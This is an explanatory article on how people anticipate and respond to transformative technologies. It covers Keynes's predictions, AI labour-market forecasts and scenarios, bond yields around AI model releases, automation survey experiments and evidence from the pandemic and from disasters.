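# Predicting how people will respond to transformative technological change

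## What does it mean to predict how people will respond to a transformative technology?

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), a short essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, predicted how people would live a hundred years later. It remains a standard example of predicting the human side of technological change, largely because half of it came true. Keynes wrote during a slump, and he thought people were too gloomy to notice that capital and technical efficiency were still growing steadily. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He also expected people to take much of the gain as free time. He thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough work to keep most of them contented, and that the hard problem would be filling the rest of the day.

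Crafts (2021) found in *The 15-Hour Week* that British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, already within the range Keynes predicted. Most of the free time he predicted did not come, at least not in the working week. British men averaged about 48 hours of paid work a week in 1931 and about 35 in 2011, with holidays averaged in. American figures show more clearly when the prediction started to fail. According to Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, the average American workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and to just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. In 1970, Keynes's prediction would still have looked more or less on course.

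Productivity growth alone could not determine how much people would work. If hourly pay rises fivefold, a worker can cut the week from 48 hours to 15 and still earn about 1.6 times as much as before, or keep working 48 hours and earn five times as much. Higher pay lets people afford more leisure, but it also increases the wages they lose for each hour off. Economic theory does not determine which effect will be stronger, and Keynes implicitly predicted that the first would be.

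It is still unclear why Keynes's prediction about leisure failed. Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Output per head kept growing after 1973, but the median American family's income growth fell from 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to 0.3% a year afterwards, so most families never got the gains that Keynes expected them to spend on leisure. This explanation fits the timing well, and better than slow-changing habits or the move to pleasanter office jobs, which was under way long before 1970. But Crafts found that by 2014 highly educated British men were doing slightly more paid work than men with little schooling, and more than their counterparts forty years earlier. If stagnant pay were the only cause, the better paid should have reduced their hours.

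Crafts also found much of the missing leisure in retirement. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect about 268,000 hours of leisure and unpaid work at home over his life, against 169,000 for his counterpart in 1931. More than two-thirds of the increase comes after he stops paid work. Somebody has to pay for those years, which is one reason to keep working long weeks before retirement. So although Keynes was wrong about the working week, he was less wrong about people wanting more time off.

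### What counts as transformative

A transformative technology is one whose effects on the economy and society are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, though many writers use the word more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions of "transformative AI", finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes three levels. Every level requires practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Nuclear weapons changed one domain, warfare, in this way, while electricity changed nearly every part of life. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reach the top level, where long-run trends in measures of human welfare change.

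Electricity alone would not meet the Industrial Revolution standard. That leaves very few past cases to learn from, so researchers borrow evidence from smaller upheavals such as pandemics and trade shocks. The definition also classes a technology by its effects, which depend partly on what people do with it, so nobody can be sure in advance that a technology will qualify.

People who argue about dates are often arguing about different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three of them:

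- **Capability**: a system that can do the work exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment**: people and firms use the system widely in products and everyday work.
- **Social transformation**: the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

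How long the gaps last depends partly on people. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But user counts measure deployment, and they are weak evidence of how soon firms will reorganise around the new tool. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe a model in which firms at first underuse even genius-level AI, because their routines are built so that hard, unusual problems seldom need solving and managers are slow to change those routines.

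### Expecting, seeing, adapting

A response is whatever people, firms and governments do because of a technological change, as distinct from what the technology can do. Responses fall roughly into three stages. The first is anticipation, when people act on a change they expect. For example, a student might avoid a course because she thinks AI will eliminate the jobs it prepares students for, even though no employer has cut any yet. In the second stage, people see the change happen, as when vacancies disappear or a colleague loses their job. The third is adaptation, the lasting shift in habits, jobs, beliefs or institutions that follows.

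The stages overlap because a technology does not reach everyone at the same time. A translator may have changed careers before a nurse has noticed any effect. One person can also be in two stages at once, such as a worker who has got used to people living longer and is saving for a retirement thirty years away.

The first stage matters more than it may seem to, because people act on what they believe about a technology, even when the belief is wrong. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, asked 10,980 American adults when AI would manage various kinds of mental work and how far it would spread. The median answers, fed into an economic model, implied a 4% fall in office and other cognitive employment by 2030. People who hold such a view have reason to act on it now, whether or not the fall happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*,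 argues that expecting very powerful AI could cause a sharp break in social life before any such system exists, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. He calls this break a "social singularity". He also criticises scenarios in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The criticism is fair up to a point, but his evidence is mostly historical analogy, which can show that resistance is possible but not how strong it would be.

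### Who responds

Households decide how much to spend and save. Workers retrain, move, strike or stay put, while firms hire and dismiss. Investors choose which companies to fund, voters reward or punish politicians, and governments tax, subsidise and regulate. Each group is hard to predict separately, and its choices also change the situation the others face.

Keynes wrote about future free time, and any forecast of men's free time that left out women's decisions about paid work was bound to miss part of what happened. About 10% of married British women had paid jobs in 1931, and 49% did in 1971. Men took on more of the housework as a result, and Crafts thinks Keynes could hardly have foreseen either change.

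Layoffs link firms together in a similar way. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm $i$ starts with $L$ jobs and chooses a share $\alpha_i$ of them to hand to AI, which costs less than a worker. Across all firms the number of displaced workers is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i L .$$

Laid-off workers used to spend part of their wages on the same firms' products. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but the lost sales are spread across all the firms. A layoff that looks profitable to one firm can therefore leave the firms as a group with fewer customers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds that high earners account for a large share of consumer spending, so displacing them cuts demand disproportionately.

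Some responses to a technology change how it develops. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats deliberate regulation, whether prompted by foresight or by accidents and public backlash, as something that could plausibly slow the development and deployment of advanced AI. A prediction that assumes the technology's path is fixed and covers only how people will cope with it omits this behavioural feedback.

### Four ways to talk about the same layoffs

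Researchers make several kinds of statement about questions such as whether AI will put large numbers of office workers out of a job, and readers often mistake one kind for another.

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or how large it will be, that someone can later score. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known claim that comes close to being one. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The claim includes a quantity and a date, but because he said "could", unemployment of 5% in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong. Adding a probability would make the claim possible to score.

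A conditional forecast says what will happen if some other event occurs. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public to suppose "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with systems that outperform all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents. In that scenario, experts expected the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half the drop, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. If progress is slower, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition wasn't met. Part of Keynes's essay is also conditional. He thought humanity might solve its economic problem within a century "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population", but both occurred during that century.

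The conditional questions also let Karger and colleagues find out what the experts disagree about. Disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the spread in their long-run forecasts than disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Most of the spread would therefore remain even if the experts agreed on when the technology would arrive.

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans, and they need not think it the most likely one. Korinek and colleagues, in a paper from Anthropic's research institute, offer three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers) is unemployed. In the modest one, AI raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage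 point. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so it would be a mistake to quote the one-in-five figure as Anthropic's forecast. They also leave out politics and the feedback loop in which layoffs depress spending and cause more layoffs. The damage could therefore be worse than in the extreme scenario, which also doesn't cover how voters would respond.

A simulation works out what happens when many actors follow stated rules. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation of individuals who affect one another, with 300 human job seekers and 25 firms. AI systems then enter the market and compete for every kind of job at 70% of the human wage. Over 30 runs, unemployment rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points. When firms could not add or cut positions, the same AI applicants raised it by 23.7 points, so letting firms expand removed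 about five-sixths of the effect. When AI cost as much as human workers, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, more than twice as much as with cheaper AI, because firms expanded less. Fofanah says the model does not estimate effects in real markets, and it holds wages fixed, which excludes wage adjustment, an obvious human response. The model does show how much a single assumption about behaviour can matter when the technology stays the same.

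### The position in late 2026

Advanced AI makes these predictions urgent. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models well exceed that. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI use had grown rapidly, but its effects on the American labour market as a whole had so far been fairly muted. Capability and deployment have therefore come before any visible social transformation.

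This could mean that the effects will stay small, or that they have barely begun. Current employment figures cannot show which is true, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. Before then, office workers may have to decide whether to retrain, and legislatures whether to pay for it.

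## Do people change their behaviour before the technology arrives?

The bond market is a good place to look for signs that people are anticipating transformative technology, because anyone who buys a thirty-year government bond in 2026 is betting on what the world will be like in 2056. If investors thought AI would make everyone rich or kill everyone within a couple of decades, lending money until 2056 would look like a poor deal, and borrowers would already have to pay higher interest.

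### Why abundance and doom should both raise interest rates

The argument starts from what economists call the Ramsey rule. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year. She is impatient and would rather have the money now. A catastrophe might also kill her before the borrower repays, in which case the loan was worth nothing to her. And if she expects to be richer next year, an extra $100 will matter less to her then than it does today. Lending is just worth her while when the interest makes up for all of this:

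$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g .$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), $\rho$ is her impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of catastrophe, $g$ is the yearly growth of her consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how much she dislikes consuming much more in one year than in another. A 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar about 1% less valuable to her if $\gamma$ is 1, and about 2% less if $\gamma$ is 2. When the market rate is below $r$, people like her spend instead of lending, so lenders become scarce and the rate rises.

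With an impatience of 1%, no risk of catastrophe and a $\gamma$ of 1, the interest rate should be 3% if consumption grows by 2% a year, and 11% if people come to expect growth of 10%. With a $\gamma$ of 2, the same change in growth would raise the rate from 5% to 21%. A risk of extinction raises the rate by increasing $\delta$. With growth at 2% and $\gamma$ back at 1, a 5% yearly risk would raise the rate from 3% to 8%.

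In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this logic to ask what investors believe about AI. Either kind of transformative AI should push rates up, since people have little reason to save for a future in which they will be very rich or dead. But rates were low. In an earlier online essay, they noted that the thirty-year real rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

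The evidence that people change their behaviour in advance is decent for growth and thin for extinction. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. But the data cover four similar countries over a few decades, and none grew at anything like 10% a year. There is no record of human extinction to study, so they looked at people who learn something new about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

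The Huntington's result is good evidence that people will act on a forecast decades in advance. But a genetic test is about one person, is close to certain and comes from a doctor, while forecasts about AI are vague and experts disagree about them.

Chow and colleagues also discuss several exceptions to the rule. Uncertainty lowers the interest rate, because people save in case things go badly. In their version of the rule with uncertain growth, the rate falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2$ times the variance of growth. With a $\gamma$ of 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by 2 points, cancelling the effect of one extra point of expected growth. People might also care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, in which case a boom that makes everybody richer gives nobody a reason to save less. Or the future might contain new things worth saving for. If AI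 leads to a drug that adds twenty healthy years, $100 in 2050 could be worth more to someone than $100 now, however rich they are by then. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The exceptions for status and new goods apply only to abundance, so an expected extinction should still raise rates.

### Saving as a race

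The Ramsey rule in this form assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what happens if they don't. In his model AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Household $i$ has capital $k_i$ on that day, the average household has $K$, and the household's share of the AI labour is proportional to

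$$\left(\frac{k_i}{K}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour, regardless of wealth. If $\lambda$ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values bring the model closer to winner-takes-all.

Maresca takes the households' beliefs about arrival dates from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, which pools many users' predictions. He assumes that productivity growth jumps to 30% a year once the technology arrives. Without the race, the one-year interest rate before the technology arrives is about 3%. With $\lambda$ at 1, it is 9.85% on Cotra's dates and 16.34% on the Metaculus dates, which put more weight on the next few years. Making the race fiercer by raising $\lambda$ to 4 adds much less, bringing the rates to 10.87% and 18.51%.

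Households in this model also save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca himself calls extreme. More saving normally pushes interest rates down, but here they rise because only capital counts towards a household's share of the AI labour, and bonds don't. Anyone who lends money gives up some of that share and wants a higher interest rate in return. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because if bonds counted too, lenders would give up nothing, and interest rates would follow the return on capital, which falls as people save more.

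Because the households are identical, they all save more and none gets ahead, so they would be better off if they could agree to stop racing. The more useful result is probably that without the race, households save less when they expect AI, and even run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, whereas with the race they save heavily. Two people who agree completely about when AI will arrive and how fast the economy will grow might therefore make opposite decisions about saving now, because they disagree about who will get the money.

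### What bond yields did when new models came out

Chow and colleagues looked mainly at the level of interest rates, which many things besides AI affect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) instead examines how rates move when news about AI comes out. It tracks yields on US government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls when demand for the bond pushes the price up. Share prices also move on AI news, as they did after the research firm Citrini published a bleak scenario in early 2026, but they are harder to interpret because they reflect beliefs about which companies will profit as well as beliefs about the whole economy.

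Long-term yields fell around the AI model releases. The average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and it lasted about six weeks after the release. Most of the decline started in the two or three weeks before the release. That could be because outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

To separate impressive releases from disappointing ones, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, where users forecast when the first general AI system will appear. The median date moved earlier around the release of 17 models, which suggests good news about the speed of progress, and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group of releases. The changes around the second group were smaller, and chance could easily explain them.

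With only 30 dates, and sixteen of them in 2025, coincidence is a serious worry. Andrews and Farboodi ran three kinds of test:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of made-up release dates, with the right number in each calendar year, and checked how often yields moved as much around those.
- **Shifted bond data.** They kept the real release dates and slid the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing releases in response to each other, but it can't use releases after early July 2025.
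- **Rank order.** They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings.

The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds examined. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if releases and yields were unrelated.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
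|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted bond data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier, shifted bond data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later, shifted bond data | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All releases, rank order | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the three weeks on either side of a release and patchy over the longer window. A longer window includes more unrelated news, so we would expect the evidence to weaken somewhat even if the effect is real.

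The pattern also held up in most of the obvious checks. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the collapse alone could have moved yields, but dropping any single date made little difference. Dropping two or three dates left the direction the same, though some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. For longer-term bonds, the pattern remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. It also remained when they drew the made-up dates from days that move markets anyway, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports.

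Arguably the most reassuring check uses only the 2025 releases. The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), came out that July and dealt mostly with earlier releases, so the 2025 ones are the closest thing to a fresh test. Yields again fell around the releases that were good news, though the estimate is less precise.

### Why did yields fall and not rise?

Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should raise interest rates, whether it makes people hopeful or frightened, but yields fell.

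Taken at face value, a fall means that investors expect slower growth, are more uncertain, or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Extreme outcomes here are extinction and a world so rich that money stops mattering, since bonds are useless in either. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how large these changes in belief would have to be. Uncertainty seems to have played little part. If changes in expected growth explain the whole fall, and $\gamma$ is 2, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. An investor who expected 2% growth in 2022 would expect about 0.5% after them. If changes in the perceived risk of extreme outcomes explain the whole fall, each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of one by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total.

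Both explanations are hard to believe. For the yearly chance of doom or bliss to fall by almost 3 percentage points, it must have started at 3% or more, unless other news kept pushing it back up between releases. Under the simple rule, a 3% chance would by itself put the real interest rate at 3% or more, but the actual thirty-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi can also rule out extreme outcomes as the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless after such an event, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices, but that ratio did change for longer-term bonds.

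In some models, yields can fall even though investors expect more growth. One comes from a newer paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mostly to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds miss out, or see their wages lose value, so they expect to be poorer and want to save. In another of Maresca's models, AI raises rates to 16%. Both models are about who gets the money, and together they suggest that the interest rate is a much worse guide to AI timelines than it first looked.

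Andrews and Farboodi discuss a less pessimistic version by the economist Ricardo Caballero. Rich households save a larger share of what they gain. If AI makes them richer, some of their extra savings go into bonds, which pushes yields down even if nobody expects to be worse off.

Another possibility is that AI makes the government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron note that when the economy grows faster, American tax revenue rises a lot while government spending rises only a little. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of existing government debt by $1.3 trillion. This explanation is plausible, but if it were the main cause, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of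 such falls.

None of these ideas explains why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because almost all of the movement comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. By late 2023, forecasters already put the probability above 95%.

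*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) complicates this evidence. It adds many more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Because the two kinds of model use much the same technology, investors may be reacting more to who will profit from AI, or to how it will spread, than to what it can do. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, the comparison Andrews and Farboodi rely on. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the good-news dates, but with less statistical significance.

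Some investors probably already trade bonds on AI news, even though the bond market has no direct connection to AI. Such trading is anticipation, but we cannot tell what the investors anticipate, because the same fall in yields is consistent with slower growth, a boom for shareholders or a healthier government budget. We also cannot learn much about ordinary savers from bond prices, which mostly reflect the decisions of people with a lot of money.

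### Workers and voters

A bondholder can change her mind in an afternoon, but a worker who retrains gives up months or years and may end up in another job that AI takes. Voters can change their minds easily, but one vote has almost no effect. So there's no reason to expect workers or voters to respond as bondholders do. Researchers have mostly studied these two groups with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups of people read different things about automation and then answer the same questions.

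For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 American workers before ChatGPT came out. On average, the workers estimated a 35% chance that they would lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. Half of them then saw a figure for the risk in their own occupation. This figure was the average guess of similar workers in a 2020 survey, though some participants read that it came from economists at Oxford. It was bad news for people who had guessed lower and good news for those who had guessed higher.

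UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. One group read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, a second group read 2030, a third read 2060, and a fourth read no date.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either one statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, or nothing. Later they could sign a real petition on Change.org.

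The experiments hardly changed how worried people were. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading any date made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology, but only 2060, the most distant date, had a significant effect by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 easier to believe. In the three-country experiment, the statements made no significant difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. But people were already pessimistic. Among those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Both experiments therefore measure the effect of one more paragraph on people who have already heard the warning.

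**Policy views** changed more at first. The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to step in by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. The balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the differences had disappeared.

Golin and Rauh found larger effects when the automation risk they showed workers was further above the workers' own guess. Workers shown a risk 50 to 100 percentage points above their guess wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 points higher and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) to be more than twice as large. The effect on taxes is still small compared with the gap among workers who saw no figure, where those with no fear of automation favoured a tax rate below 15% and those certain of losing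 their jobs favoured a rate of about a third. This is probably because fearful workers also differ in other ways that make them favour higher taxes, and because some people who saw a frightening figure didn't believe it.

Menon and Zhang found no meaningful change in support for retraining programmes or a basic income. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two experiments. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were about the same size, each had roughly 610 people, too few to distinguish a 5-point difference on a yes-or-no question from chance. Most of the effects in the three-country experiment were smaller than that. The results may also differ because a date for AI in general is less personal than a number for one's own occupation.

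In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers who got bad news said they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely to retrain or change occupation. They were also less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. One explanation is that retraining requires knowing which jobs will survive, and joining a union doesn't. A truck driver who believes the forecast still doesn't know what to retrain as. If that's right, better information about which jobs are safe might change behaviour more than stronger warnings would, though none of these experiments tested this.

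Among people who read no statement, 45% said they would sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that by 3 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but the pessimistic result is better described as alarm failing to increase it.

Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey, well after the question, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they couldn't tell whether any of the statements changed what people did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

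All this evidence comes from short texts that people read once. Years of news, or seeing a friend lose her job, might change behaviour far more. But the results suggest that a forecast alone, even a frightening one, won't make most workers prepare or most voters organise.

### Students who avoid computer science

Students can act early more easily than most workers can. Someone choosing a degree in 2026 is preparing for the job market of 2030, and she can switch subjects with little trouble before the course starts. If forecasts about AI change anyone's career plans, they should change the plans of people choosing degrees.

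Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in 2025 and again in 2026, and AI could have contributed in two ways. Some students may have avoided the subject in anticipation, because they expected AI to write all the software by 2030. Others may have been reacting to what they had already seen, such as an older brother with a computer science degree who couldn't find work. Both probably happened, and enrolment totals don't show how much each contributed.

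Some of the fall may have little to do with AI. Computer science had been one of the fastest-growing subjects, and booms like that tend to end when hiring slows, as one did after the dot-com crash, when enrolment dropped for years. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which alone would have put some students off. Graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on foreign students, so visa rules could account for part of any fall there. Some students may also have moved to new degrees in AI or data science, which colleges don't always count as computer science.

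Better data could help show why enrolment is falling. If students are anticipating AI, enrolment should also be falling in other subjects where people expect AI to take over the work, such as translation or accounting, even where graduates can still find jobs. If students are reacting to a bad job market, the fall should be largest where entry-level hiring has dropped most, and it should reverse if hiring recovers.

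## What do people do once a large change is plain to see?

Once a change has arrived, researchers can count what people do instead of guessing what they expect. AI has not yet changed daily life enough for researchers to collect many such counts, so the best measurements come from other upheavals, including a pandemic, a surge of cheap imports and a machine that took farm labourers' winter work. The responses varied widely. Americans changed their shopping habits within a few weeks in early 2020, while many factory workers harmed by competition from Chinese imports had not recovered after nearly twenty years.

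### Staying home without an order

In March 2020 Americans went to shops, restaurants and cinemas much less often. Many states and counties ordered people to stay at home at about the same time. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses to check whether the orders caused the drop. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April.

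Governments issued stay-at-home orders as the virus spread, when frightened people might have stayed home anyway. A simple comparison of counties with and without an order, which suggests that orders cut visits by about half, could therefore overstate their effect. Goolsbee and Syverson instead compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone (a group of counties that share a labour market) but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did. People in all four places had much the same reasons to be afraid. In other zones, both sides issued orders, but on different dates.

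In simplified form, their equation for visits to business $i$ in week $t$ is

$$\ln(\text{visits}_{it}) = a_i + b_{zt} + \beta\,\text{order}_{ct} + \gamma\,\text{deaths}_{ct} .$$

Here $a_i$ is the business's usual level of traffic, and $b_{zt}$ captures everything that affected the whole commuting zone that week, including shared fear. The order term is 1 if the county had an order and 0 if not, and the last term adjusts for COVID deaths in the county. They estimated $\beta$ at −0.076, which means an order cut visits by about 7%.

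That is why they attribute only 7 of the 60 percentage points to legal orders. Even 7 is probably too many, because an order cut visits by 7% of those that would have remained without it. A shop that would have kept 43 of every 100 customers keeps about 40 under an order, so the order accounts for about 3 percentage points.

The result has held up well. The estimate was almost the same in zones where one side never had an order as in zones where both sides had orders but on different dates. Lifting an order increased customer numbers by about as little as imposing one had reduced them. When Goolsbee and Syverson repeated the analysis with later data, they found effects of 7.7% in the summer of 2020 and 8.9% the following winter.

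Fear explains much of the rest. Visits started to fall before most of the orders, and they fell further in counties with more deaths. Some epidemic models now include this reaction. People also avoided crowds. At the low point, traffic was down by more than 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry and by about 45% at the quietest fifth.

However, the other 53 points may not be purely individual choice. The comparison captures only differences across a border, so those points also include the effects of anything that affected both sides, such as an employer closing its offices or an Illinois order that alarmed people in Iowa. Visits are also an imperfect measure of spending, since someone might shop half as often and buy twice as much each time.

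The rules did strongly affect where people went. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27%. Someone who knew only the rules could have predicted which businesses would gain customers from others, but would have badly misjudged the total number of visits.

### Why panic is rare

Most of these shoppers were frightened, but they weren't panicking. Disaster researchers have repeatedly found fear without panic. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center and found that panic was extremely rare. By panic he meant wild flight, aimless running about or hysterical breakdown. People in a disaster look for their relatives, and many go towards the damage to help. Survivors typically carry out more than 90%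 of rescues.

Quarantelli thought people panic only in the unusual case where they face a sudden threat to their lives in a confined space, believe they can still escape, and expect no help from those around them. A nightclub fire can meet all these conditions, but even then panic is less common than people assume. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club that killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room, and most queued calmly at two side exits. Some pushed or climbed over tables once smoke and flames came in. Clarke thinks fewer would have died if people had felt urgency sooner.

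It is harder to say exactly how rare panic is. Quarantelli told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only a very few marginal cases of panic, but Clarke acknowledges that nobody has done a full statistical survey of disasters. Much of Clarke's evidence is survivors' testimony, and people who shoved others aside may not admit it. Mawson (2005) also concluded that mass panic is uncommon, including in combat and air raids. But *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* notes that in some evacuations people look after themselves and fail to coordinate. The evidence suggests that people usually, though not always, help each other.

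The famous counterexample is Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938 in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Newspapers reported a national panic. According to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*, the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard the broadcast. In Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*, the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell points out that Cantril counted about 1.2 million of them as "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" without defining these words, and an excited listener may have been enjoying the show. *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) notes that Cantril found only a small percentage of panic responses.

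According to Poynter, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the story because they felt threatened by radio. They also cite a survey that the broadcaster, CBS, commissioned the next day, which found that few people had tuned in. CBS had its own reasons to play the episode down, so its account is somewhat suspect too. Some listeners probably were badly scared, but there is no good evidence that large numbers fled.

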